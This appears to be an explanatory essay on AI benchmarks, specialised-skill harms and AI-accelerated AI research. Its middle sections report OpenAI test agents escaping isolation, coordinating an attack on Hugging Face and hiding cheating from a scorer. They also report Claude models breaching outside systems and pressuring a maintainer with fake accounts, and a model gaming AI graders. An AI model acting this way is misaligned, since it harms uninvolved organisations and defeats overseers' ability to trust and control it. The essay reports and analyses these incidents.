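The 99.9% score depends on the software around the model. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% under the benchmark's standard interface, according to MindStudio's *GPT-6 Astra Benchmarks*. OpenAI got the higher score with an adapter that preserves the model's reasoning from one step to the next. MindStudio, which sells AI software, considers this fair if the finished product works the same way, and objects only that OpenAI's chart puts the result next to those of older models that had no such help. As in the calculator problem of Burnell and colleagues, the score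 measures the model and its software together.

Even 62.7% is a large rise from less than 1%, and it counts against the idea that frontier models only repeat what they have practised. The ARC Prize Foundation cautioned that a nearly perfect score does not prove general intelligence. The games are short and have fixed rules, and each level ends in a clear success. Developers can also practise on the games the foundation has published, so some of the improvement may come from skill at this kind of puzzle.

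Epoch AI got a less encouraging result when it had models play *Earthborne Rangers*, a complex board game, repeatedly to see whether they would improve. In July, *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported little evidence that they learned from experience. GPT-6 Astra came out two months later, so that finding may already be out of date. But learning the rules of a small game within one session differs from improving at a job over weeks, which a model with fixed weights can do only from its notes.

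### Contamination and training to the test

A high score can also mislead if the benchmark's questions or answers got into the model's training data, a problem called contamination. The best check is to compare the model's scores on questions the developer could have seen with its scores on questions the developer could not have seen.

FrontierMath offers a way to check for contamination, where a model scores well because it was trained on the test problems. OpenAI paid for the benchmark and has access to 28 of the 48 Tier 4 problems and their solutions, while Epoch AI withholds the other 20. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems OpenAI could see and 55% of those it could not. With so few problems, the difference could easily be due to chance, but contamination would have produced the opposite pattern. Memorisation is even less plausible as an explanation for the mathematical results of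 2026, because nobody had a proof of the Riemann hypothesis for a model to memorise.

In computer security, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures how well a model can exploit software flaws. It scored 39% on a version that the benchmark's makers rebuilt without historical flaws, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. The model may have read detailed published descriptions of the old flaws in training. The new questions may also be harder, in which case memory explains only part of the drop. A score of 39% on unfamiliar flaws is still alarming for anyone who defends a network.

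Even without leaked answers, developers can distort a model's benchmark score by training it on tasks like those in the benchmark. Hong and colleagues compare this to teaching a school student to pass the SAT, where the student does improve, but mostly at the SAT. Something similar can happen when an AI grades the work. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz wrote that GPT-6.2 Astra seemed very good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly, which might not be what the user wanted. He thought it could solve extremely hard problems but had great difficulty telling what the user had asked for. This is one critic's impression, though it fits the low score Hong found for the same model.

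Companies that run benchmarks respond by hiding more questions and replacing tests that have become too easy, which can also change the gap between models' scores. When GPT-6 Astra came out, it was five points behind Fable 5.1 on the index of the testing company Artificial Analysis. TRT Haber's *Yapay zekada liderlik yarışı* reported that within about a week the company revised the index twice and raised the share of hidden tests from 20% to 45%. The gap shrank to two points and then to nothing, although neither model had changed.

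### What a win on a benchmark supports

When an AI outperforms people on a test, the safest inference is that it will also outperform them on new questions of the same kind, under the same conditions. A model that solves nearly all of Tier 4, including problems its developer has never seen, will probably solve other hard problems with definite answers. It is also reasonable to expect the model to do better than its predecessors at most things, because scores tend to rise together from one generation of models to the next. But that expectation comes from how developers build models, and success in mathematics adds only a little to it.

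How far superiority in one domain extends to others seems to depend more on a task's form than on its difficulty. Models have advanced fastest where a program can check the answer, a failed attempt wastes few resources, and the problem is already stated exactly. Proofs and most coding have all three features, while planning an experiment has them to a lesser degree. On this evidence, outperforming people in mathematics supports a fairly confident guess about coding, a weaker one about scientific research, and almost none about whether a model could run a hospital. Alexandr Wang, who ranked tasks by how much intellect they require, concluded instead that an AI able to prove the Riemann hypothesis could do the others.

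Wins in several unlike domains are much stronger evidence of general ability than wins in one, particularly if the developer did not train for them. Fable 5.2's result with robot arms and GPT-6 Astra's with unfamiliar games are better evidence than another theorem would be. An employer would learn even more from a trial on the actual job, with the usual vague instructions and somebody competent to judge the result.

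The form of a task is unrelated to how much harm it can do. Breaking into a computer is much more like proving a theorem than running a hospital, because the attacker can try many times and knows at once when an attempt has worked.

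## Whether specialised skill can cause widespread harm

The harm a specialised skill can do depends on where the intention comes from, what the machine can access and how fast it acts, since speed leaves people less time to step in. The systems that have caused alarm since 2010 differ a good deal in all three respects. They range from programs that could only trade to agents that could organise hundreds of other agents.

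### The flash crash of 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices fell 5 to 6% in a few minutes and recovered almost as fast. They had already dropped more than 4% that day, largely because of bad economic news from Europe. Staff at two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), reconstructed what happened in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010).

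An investment firm used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts tied to a share index, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against falling prices. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the program sold at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

Other firms' high-frequency trading programs, which buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and then began selling them to one another. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but ended up with only about 200 more than they had started with. These trades counted as volume, so the first program sold faster. For example, if real demand leads to 20,000 contracts being traded a minute, the program might sell 1,800 of them. If other programs then trade the same contracts among themselves until the volume reaches 60,000,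 it sells 5,400, although there are no new buyers. The first program finished selling in about 20 minutes, while an earlier sale of similar size had taken more than five hours.

At about a quarter to three, an automatic safeguard stopped trading in the futures for five seconds, and their price began to recover. But the disruption spread to individual shares, and many of the most extreme trades came after the pause. More than 20,000 trades were made at prices at least 60% above or below those of a few moments earlier, some at a penny and some at $100,000. Most shares were back near their normal prices by about three o'clock, and the exchanges cancelled the most extreme trades.

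The firm did not intend to crash the market. US prosecutors later charged a British trader, Navinder Sarao, with contributing to the crash by placing fake orders, and he pleaded guilty to market manipulation, but how much he affected the market that afternoon is disputed. Chilton (2010), a CFTC commissioner, concluded in the statement *Crash Cart* that there was "no one culprit". None of the programs had general intelligence. They did widespread damage because the markets had given them direct access to each other and because they acted faster than anyone could follow, as Wiener had worried machines would.

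The recovery is just as important. In his *Statement of Commissioner Bart Chilton Regarding Preliminary CFTC-SEC Staff Findings*, Bart Chilton called for "deep breath mechanisms", short automatic halts that give a market time to settle. Halts work well in a market because stopping it does little harm and an exchange can cancel trades, which isn't possible with infections.

### Forty thousand toxic molecules

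In 2022 Fabio Urbina and his colleagues at an American drug-discovery company reported that they had made one of their models look for toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. In under six hours it proposed some 40,000, including known chemical-warfare agents and new molecules that it predicted would be even more toxic.

Nobody made any of the molecules. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of computer methods for designing cancer drugs, therefore points out that the experiment showed the model was easy to redirect, but not that the new molecules were toxic. The toxicity predictions could be wrong, especially for molecules unlike any that chemists have tested. The experiment also didn't show that the model would help an attacker much. Existing chemical weapons are deadly, so an attacker would gain little from a list of thousands of alternatives they could not make.

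The experiment is a more serious version of Samuel's give-away checkers, since the model worked just as well when given the opposite goal. But people chose that goal, in this case to warn others. The model also had no access to a laboratory, so it sped up only the first stage of making a weapon.

### Biology: the novices and the experts

A language model can also help with later stages by explaining laboratory work and suggesting why an experiment failed. Frontier models have outperformed experts on written benchmarks of these abilities. Such benchmarks leave out the hands-on skill that biologists acquire by practice, so they do not show whether the models make a beginner better at laboratory work.

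The best evidence comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a randomised trial with 153 novices in the summer of 2025. One group could use AI models and the internet, and the other only the internet. Both attempted real laboratory tasks of a kind that could be useful in medicine or a weapons programme. About 5% of the AI group completed the core tasks, compared with about 7% of the other group, a difference that was not statistically significant.

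This is reassuring about those models and users, but it is weaker evidence than it sounds. Only about nine people finished, so the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Even if ten people in the AI group had finished instead of four, chance could still have plausibly explained the difference. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of those differences was statistically significant either. When the researchers pooled the tasks, their best estimate was that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 times (a hindrance) to 2.62 times. The models were also more than a year old by the autumn of 2026, and the trial did not test how much AI helps experts.

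In *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026), Anthropic treated Opus 5.5 as having reached the company's lower threshold, which covers known chemical and biological weapons. In November, it judged that a stronger model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not reached the higher threshold, which covers new weapons.

The first decision is consistent with the trial, because a company can apply safeguards when it cannot rule out a danger, even if it has not shown that the danger exists. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also wrote in an October reply to a critic that the company had seen "concerning results" in trials of how much its models help people with biology, and that it had blocked possible attempts to use them for biological weapons. Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces the reply in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. The filters that block such attempts also refuse many legitimate requests, and Amodei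 wrote that competitors use this to win customers among biologists.

For the higher threshold, Anthropic had teams of experts work with Mythos 5.2 for 16 hours on a scenario about either rare-earth metals or viruses that infect bacteria. Mowshowitz quotes the results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have completed the task in that time without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5. But no report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model overrated the novelty of small changes to existing work and relied on research that was only superficially relevant.

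An expert can therefore save weeks with the model and still end up with a plan that would probably fail. The model lacks judgment, as in Epoch AI's tests of office work, and judgment is harder to measure than speed. Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic's decision but complained that nobody had specified what score would have changed it. He also doubted that this kind of exercise would catch a sudden improvement in advance. Anthropic had revised the definition of the higher threshold only a few months earlier, according to its August *Risk Report* (2026), so the decision is hard to compare with older ones.

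In all of this work, the user would have to supply both the intention to cause harm and the access to a laboratory. The company controls access to Mythos 5.2 and sells another version, Fable 5.2, which is the same model with stricter safeguards, mainly in biology and computer security, so two people using equally capable AI can get very different amounts of help.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

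The agents that broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data, did so without a malicious user. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of how well AI can exploit flaws in software. To pass, an agent had to use a given flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data. The test's makers had not realised that some of the tasks were impossible.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what followed. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote it with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety. On 8 July, an agent with an impossible task found a way to leave messages for other agents, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from each other. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack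 on Hugging Face. According to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), people had thought until this investigation that only one or two agents attacked the company.

The agents' main motive seems to have been to pass the test. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the right flag for any task, but they had read a paper about ExploitGym and inferred that an automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. They therefore tried to learn how the scorer worked so that they could deceive or tamper with it, and this led to the attack on Hugging Face. Stealing the answers was a lesser motive. In a summary of the findings, Greenblatt (2026) adds that the agents rarely seemed to want to deceive people, though they did try to hide the evidence of cheating from the scorer.

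As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI had never installed the check that the agents were trying to defeat, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had. Instead, 700 agents attacked a real company because they wrongly inferred that the check existed. They were highly skilled at computer security but poor at judging whether the attack was necessary or acceptable, even though some recognised in their written reasoning that it was outside their task.

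The attack also needed project management skills, which are unrelated to computer security. One agent coordinated much of the work and sent hundreds of assignments, which other agents often divided and passed on. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments whose results would help the rest. The group developed rules for vetoing or pausing a plan.

The agents worked much faster than the people in charge. OpenAI did not know that its agents were attacking Hugging Face, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). In its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, OpenAI attributes most of the activity to a research prototype that it did not intend to release. Withholding a model from release therefore does not protect against dangers that arise while the developer is testing it.

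The three researchers spent only six days at OpenAI and had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove confidential information from what they published, though they say they disclosed any removal that was important to their conclusions. They did not study how much damage the attack did, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, or the agents' compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, which continued after 13 July. One of the investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the incident a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". This is a personal forecast that the evidence about July cannot confirm.

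### California's lawsuit and the incidents at Anthropic

On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* quotes him dismissing "science fiction fantasies of rogue AI systems" and calling the attack the predictable result of a culture that puts growth before safety. The state argues that OpenAI broke California's unfair competition law by misleading people about safety, and that the company's testing is a public nuisance, meaning conduct that harms or endangers a whole community. It wants a court to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged conduct, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

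Bonta said the attack was one of 80 known incidents. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) explains that OpenAI reported losing control of agents during testing in more than 80 cases, so these are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. One allegation is that OpenAI's models obtained non-public data from Australian government websites in June. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has found. No court has ruled on the case.

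OpenAI is right that it is not alone. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four tests in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. Anthropic searched about 481 million records of its models' work and found no other case as severe.

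In a fifth incident, during a test by the UK AI Security Institute in July, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) reports that no harm resulted, but that when the institute replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, the model attacked just as often. This result makes it harder to argue that these incidents show only that somebody connected a machine wrongly. Anthropic made roughly that argument in a letter to Congress and later walked it back, according to Nathan Calvin, the critic whom Amodei was answering in October.

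Access is still the easiest part to control. Anthropic had models of the Mythos class in February but did not release them generally until June. Amodei says the company first gave them to a limited group of partners for defensive work, and that many companies secured their systems in that time. The delay gave defenders more time to prepare for outside attackers, but it could not have prevented an incident inside a laboratory.

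### The attack on lattice cryptography

Breaking the encryption that almost everyone uses would be more dangerous than breaking into one company's computers. On 30 November, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, with results found by an internal Claude model. Lattice cryptography relies on geometric problems that should be too hard even for a quantum computer, which uses quantum physics to do some calculations far faster than an ordinary computer. One paper describes a new attack. The other three support the security of some lattice systems, as The Record reported in *AI "encryption-breaking" discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (December 2026).

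The attack is a quasi-polynomial quantum algorithm for certain lattice problems. "Quasi-polynomial" describes how the number of steps grows with the size of the problem. Suppose an old method needs 2ⁿ steps for a problem of size n and a new one needs n to the power log₂ n. For a problem of size 1,024, the old method needs 2¹⁰²⁴ steps and the new one needs 2¹⁰⁰. That is far fewer, but a machine doing a billion billion steps a second would still take about 40,000 years. An algorithm can therefore change what cryptographers believe about a problem long before anyone can use it to read an encrypted message.

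The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, concluded in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (November 2026) that the attack does not break ML-KEM or ML-DSA. These are the US standards for exchanging secret keys and for digital signatures. The panel expects the attack to improve, but advised organisations to keep moving to encryption designed to resist quantum computers. On 3 December NIST, the US agency responsible for the standards, said it remained confident in them.

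In the same week, US officials urged a faster move for a different reason: unpublished discoveries about the encryption now in use. They saw no "immediate and widespread threat", according to another report in The Record. An organisation that delayed the move because of Anthropic's paper might therefore become less safe.

The lattice attack complicates Bostrom's list of six superpowers, which leaves out mathematics. A model that only proves theorems could in principle find a flaw in a standard that banks and governments depend on. It would have no reason to exploit the flaw and no access to anyone's messages, but whoever read the proof first might have both. In this case the developer published the result and experts examined it within days, but a criminal group or an intelligence agency would have kept it secret.

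### What the agents no longer needed from people

The table compares the main cases, from the narrowest system to the most general behaviour.

| Case | Source of the goal | Speed | Access | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trading programs, 2010 | A firm that wanted to limit its losses | Minutes | Direct connections to the markets | Sudden losses, mostly reversed within the hour |
| Drug-discovery model, 2022 | Researchers who wanted to give a warning | Six hours to propose the molecules | No laboratory | A list of predictions |
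| AI help for novices, 2025 | The people running the trial | Limited by laboratory work | A laboratory, through the participants | No significant benefit from AI |
| Agents at Hugging Face, 2026 | A test that OpenAI had set | Hours to days | The internet and company systems | A break-in at a real company |
| Lattice attack, 2026 | Research at Anthropic | Limited by the lack of a powerful enough quantum computer | No one's messages | Current standards hold |

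The harm from the specialised systems depended on outside conditions. The trading programs did damage because the market was fragile, and the drug-discovery model could do none unless a person misused it. At Hugging Face, people supplied a harmless goal, and the agents chose the target, found their own access and recruited each other. Specialist skill let them break in, but their general ability to plan led them to a company nobody had asked them to attack.

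However, the agents' generality did not make the harm larger. They broke into Hugging Face and compromised OpenAI's own infrastructure, but WannaCry, a cruder program, had disrupted health care in 2017. Narrow skill is enough to harm a great many people if defences are weak enough. More general ability reduces the need for a malicious person, so most people's unwillingness to cause a disaster provides less protection.

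People who think that only generally superior AI endangers everyone can fairly reply that none of these cases came close to doing so. The flash crash lasted less than an hour, the molecules were never made and the encryption standards held. But the agents at Hugging Face were dangerous even though they were far from superior in general and wasted days on a check that did not exist.

### Why METR judged the risk to be low

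In its August *Risk Report*, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. It claimed, among other things, that its models were unlikely to have powerful hidden abilities and very unlikely to have severe, widespread misalignment that nobody had noticed. METR examined the argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026).

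Jurkovic and colleagues agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low as of July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the *Risk Report* "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

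The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the *Risk Report*. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but made no redactions. The evaluator had a reason to be gentle because it depended on Anthropic's permission, so its criticism of the safeguards carries some weight.

METR's reason matters more than its verdict because models made safe by good goals from their training might stay safe as they improved, whereas if they were safe because they could not yet do enough damage, every improvement would weaken the case for their safety. Anthropic's *Risk Report* says that abilities and behaviour could change suddenly as models grow. Mythos 5.2 came out less than three weeks after METR published its review, and Mowshowitz agreed only tentatively that the risk from misalignment was still low.

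## Whether skill at AI research leads to superiority in everything else

If Anthropic's models are safe mainly because of what they cannot yet do, the speed at which they improve matters a great deal. AI now does a growing share of the work to improve them. Bostrom noted that an AI very good at AI research could use that skill to gain others. It could also build a successor that is even better at AI research, and the process could repeat.

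This process would not become Good's intelligence explosion, however, if each improvement took longer to find than the last.

### A model of AI that improves AI

In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson examine how much AI could improve through better software alone. They leave out better chips because chip factories take years to build. Software efficiency means how much AI work a given set of chips can do. The crucial quantity is r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort so far doubles.

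Suppose that AI does all the research. Each time efficiency doubles, the same chips do research twice as fast. But to double efficiency again, the AI must multiply the total effort so far by 2^(1/r). Each doubling therefore takes

2^(1/r) ÷ 2

times as long as the one before. If r is 1, this comes to 1 and the pace is steady. If r is 2, each doubling takes about 0.71 times as long as the last, and if r is 0.5, it takes twice as long. The table gives the length of each doubling in months, assuming that the first takes a year.

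| r | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 | 24 | 48 | 96 | 192 |
| 0.8 | 12 | 14.3 | 17 | 20.2 | 24 |
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 1.2 | 12 | 10.7 | 9.5 | 8.5 | 7.6 |
| 2 | 12 | 8.5 | 6 | 4.2 | 3 |

When r is below 1, software keeps improving, but more and more slowly. When r is slightly above 1, progress speeds up only modestly at first. At 1.2, five doublings take about four years, compared with five years at an r of 1. At 2, the model implies infinitely many doublings within three and a half years, which is impossible, so r would have to fall as software approached its limits.

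Researchers can't yet measure r in a laboratory where AI does all the research, so they estimate it from past data by comparing how fast research effort and efficiency grew. Epoch AI estimates r at roughly 0.8 for the chess engine Stockfish and 1.4 for image recognition, with wide margins of error. Eth and Davidson rely largely on this kind of evidence and conclude that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns.

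Later that year, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Davidson and Houlden used a range for r of 0.4 to 3.6, with a central value of 1.2. They also allowed for an upper limit to software and for diminishing returns to parallel work, since a million copies working for a week would probably achieve less than one researcher working for 19,000 years. They estimated a chance of about 60% that full automation would compress more than three years of progress into less than one, and about 20% that it would compress more than ten. These percentages are closer to informed judgment than to measurement, because the range for r includes both progress that quickly fizzles out and progress that accelerates very rapidly.

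The historical estimates are also flawed because AI companies hired more researchers and bought more computing power at the same time, which makes it hard to tell how much progress extra researchers would have made with the same number of chips. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to separate the two effects using data from four AI companies. In one version of their analysis, researchers could easily make up for a lack of computing power, but in a version that accounted for the growing size of experiments at the frontier, they hardly could. Ho and Whitfill later wrote that the debate rests on shakier data and assumptions than most people realise, and recommended experiments as the best way to improve them.

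### The limit set by unautomated work

Before AI does all the research, the part it cannot do holds back the rest. Suppose a research project takes 100 days, of which 90 go on writing code and analysing results, and 10 on a step that AI cannot speed up, such as waiting for an experiment to finish. If AI does the 90 days' work instantly, the project still takes 10 days. Automating 90% of the work at no cost in time therefore gives at most a tenfold speed-up. In general,

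speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

where p is the share of the original time that AI affects and s is how many times faster that share becomes. If AI does the 90 days' work ten times faster rather than instantly, the project takes 19 days and the speed-up is only 5.3. If AI affects half the work, no amount of speed can do more than double the pace.

An enormous increase in code can therefore add little to research output. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, discussed the same limit on the forum LessWrong, where a reader pointed out that if researchers used to spend half their time on things other than coding, and those things were a strict bottleneck, faster coding could at most double their output, provided that none of the code was wasted. If a company's researchers now produce eight times as much code, either they are writing a lot that they would not have bothered to write before, or the bottleneck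 is not strict. Kwa notes that some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusions.

The tenfold limit holds only while the last tenth of the work stays the same. Automating half of that tenth would raise the limit to twentyfold. Eth and Davidson also expect better algorithms to make experiments and training runs cheaper and faster, as they have in the past. That would shorten the wait in the example, though perhaps not by much if researchers respond with bigger experiments.

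### Chollet, Thorstad and the replies

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the ARC benchmarks, rejected the idea in *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017). He argued that a brain is only one part of what makes a person capable. Much of the rest comes from the body, the surroundings and above all civilisation, so a better brain alone would not achieve much more. He added that self-improving systems already exist, such as science, which makes the tools that scientists use. Science employs far more people than it did a century ago, yet in his view it advances at a steady rate because the easy discoveries come first and bottlenecks appear everywhere.

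Eliezer Yudkowsky replied the same year in *A Reply to Francois Chollet on Intelligence Explosion*. He wrote that human brains evolved for life on the savannah but have also designed spacecraft, so a brain is less tied to its surroundings than Chollet supposed. He also objected that Chollet's comparison with science leaves out the central step, improving the intelligence itself, because scientists have improved almost everything about their work except their own brains. Yudkowsky had argued in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) that human evolution shows no sign of sharply diminishing returns to better brains.

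Both men have a good point. Chollet is right that intelligence needs something to work on, which for AI research means chips and experiments. But his example cannot settle the matter, because the researcher in it stays the same, which makes it a poor guide to a loop that changes the researcher. Human evolution is not much better as evidence, because natural selection did not use each improved brain to design the next.

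In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad puts more weight on diminishing returns. His best-known example is computer chips. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years for decades, but sustaining that pace took more than 18 times as many researchers by 2014 as in the early 1970s. Thorstad concludes that ideas get harder to find, and that anyone who predicts decades of accelerating growth needs very strong evidence.

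The example is weaker evidence against an explosion than it seems. Eighteen times as many researchers is a little over four doublings of effort, and 43 years of progress at this rate is about 21 doublings of transistors, so r, the number of doublings of transistors per doubling of effort, was about 5. Chip research had become much harder, but r was still far above the level needed for an explosion. No explosion happened because faster chips did not do the research themselves. Diminishing returns in the ordinary sense, where each new idea takes more effort than the last, are compatible with any value of r, and only an r below 1 would stop the acceleration.

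Thorstad also points out that exponential increases in computing power have often led to only steady gains in performance, as in chess ratings. But whether gains look steady depends heavily on the scale used to measure them. Every 400 points added to a player's rating multiplies their odds against the same opponent by ten, so a steady rise in rating is exponential growth in the odds of winning. His demand for strong evidence is much harder to answer, given how uncertain the estimates of r are.

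David Chalmers addressed diminishing returns in *The Singularity* (2010). His argument depends on a "proportionality thesis", that an increase in intelligence leads to at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He thought a 10% increase in intelligence might well increase design ability by more than 10%, because Alan Turing helped to invent the computer and the gap in ability between him and an average person was fairly small. The example is only suggestive. Computers would probably have been invented without Turing, since Konrad Zuse had a programmable one working in Berlin by 1941, and nobody knows how to measure the gap between Turing and an average person as a percentage.

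### How fast Anthropic is improving its models

By autumn 2026 the debate had better evidence than analogies. From August to October, METR's staff spent eleven weeks studying internal data at Anthropic, including benchmark scores of unreleased models, figures on computing power and about 15 interviews. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* came out on 5 November. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes its main conclusion, that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple was 1.3 or 3. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI.

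The estimate comes mostly from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores on that index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that faster growth in computing power for training did not cause this acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of it, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). If the pace has doubled, it would be only about 1.2 times the earlier pace without AI's help.

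METR gives several reasons for caution. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate how much the models have improved in general, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. The result also depends on the method. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable analyses gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the figure was 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Outsiders can't resolve this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said that disclosing what was behind the speed-up could give others "a roadmap" to go faster, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

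In informal polls, Anthropic employees who used its best internal model gave a much higher figure, saying on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. Even if the employees were right, the company need not have become 12 times as fast, because by the bottleneck formula, making about 55% of the work 12 times as fast would only double the overall pace.

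In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its research in August, up from under 1% in February. People supervised the work, and the estimate used ratings from Anthropic's own models, which is a serious weakness because models often overrate AI work. If Claude did that 26% instantly and affected nothing else, the company would be about 1.35 times as fast as before. Most of a doubling in speed would therefore have to come from AI's help with work that people lead, and that is what Anthropic's staff told METR.

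The rise from 1% to 26% in six months is more striking than the 26% itself. Mowshowitz quotes the writer Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated from Anthropic's data that Claude would lead most of the company's research by mid-2027 and perhaps nearly all of it by the end of 2027. The last part of the trend is the hardest to predict because companies automate the easiest work first.

A single good tool could double the pace once and leave it there, whatever the value of r, so a doubled pace is not yet an explosion. The feedback model predicts that the pace will keep rising as AI models improve, and one year's data can hardly show that. METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it isn't confident of this because it changed its mind about bottlenecks several times during the study.

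Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for dramatic acceleration, whether observed or expected. In its August *Risk Report*, Anthropic judged its models to be below the early warning level. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed that level. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reported that METR also thought the public version understated the pace of progress. On 10 November, five days after METR published its findings, Anthropic said in an amended filing for its share offering that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". Counting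 expected progress is a sensible way to use a threshold meant as a warning, though the wording also lets Anthropic avoid saying that its current models have caused dramatic acceleration.

### What OpenAI's agents can do alone

OpenAI has published less about its overall pace and more about individual tasks. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, an update from 18 November, its agents completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. These are averages, and the rates vary greatly between kinds of work. The table combines OpenAI's figures with two more from iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

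| Task | Completed without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code that serves models to users | 25% |

These differences do not fit well with the pattern that AI does best where a program can check the result, because code is usually easier to check than an answer to a technical question. The coding tasks may be harder, or may involve systems too large for any quick test to cover.

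Researchers also choose which tasks to give the agents. If they learned over the summer what the agents were good at, the success rate would have risen even if the agents had not improved. If they began assigning harder tasks, the rate would understate the agents' improvement. OpenAI acknowledges this problem.

*OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (Infobae, 2026) reports that 27 of 28 OpenAI researchers preferred the latest internal model to the help of a mid-career engineer who had a 2024 model. OpenAI's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement uses a very similar comparison. But the main ideas still come mostly from people. Researchers credited people with every key idea they named for GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, some pre-training researchers said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent, and one credited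 it with important insights.

The pace of OpenAI's results has changed much less than its use of agents. In October the average researcher ran the equivalent of 5.7 agent workdays a day, about 11 times as much as in May. But on OpenAI's internal version of the Epoch index, its models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025, about 17% faster than the 14 points a year that Epoch AI measured for the field since late 2024. This comparison is rough because the two periods overlap and the indexes may differ, and most of the extra agent work is too recent to have affected many finished models. The increase is still much smaller than the doubling at Anthropic. OpenAI expects tasks that are hard to automate to take up a larger share of researchers' time, and says that both these tasks and limits on computing power could slow progress, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone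 on the road to self-improving AI* (2026).

### Two tests of research without people

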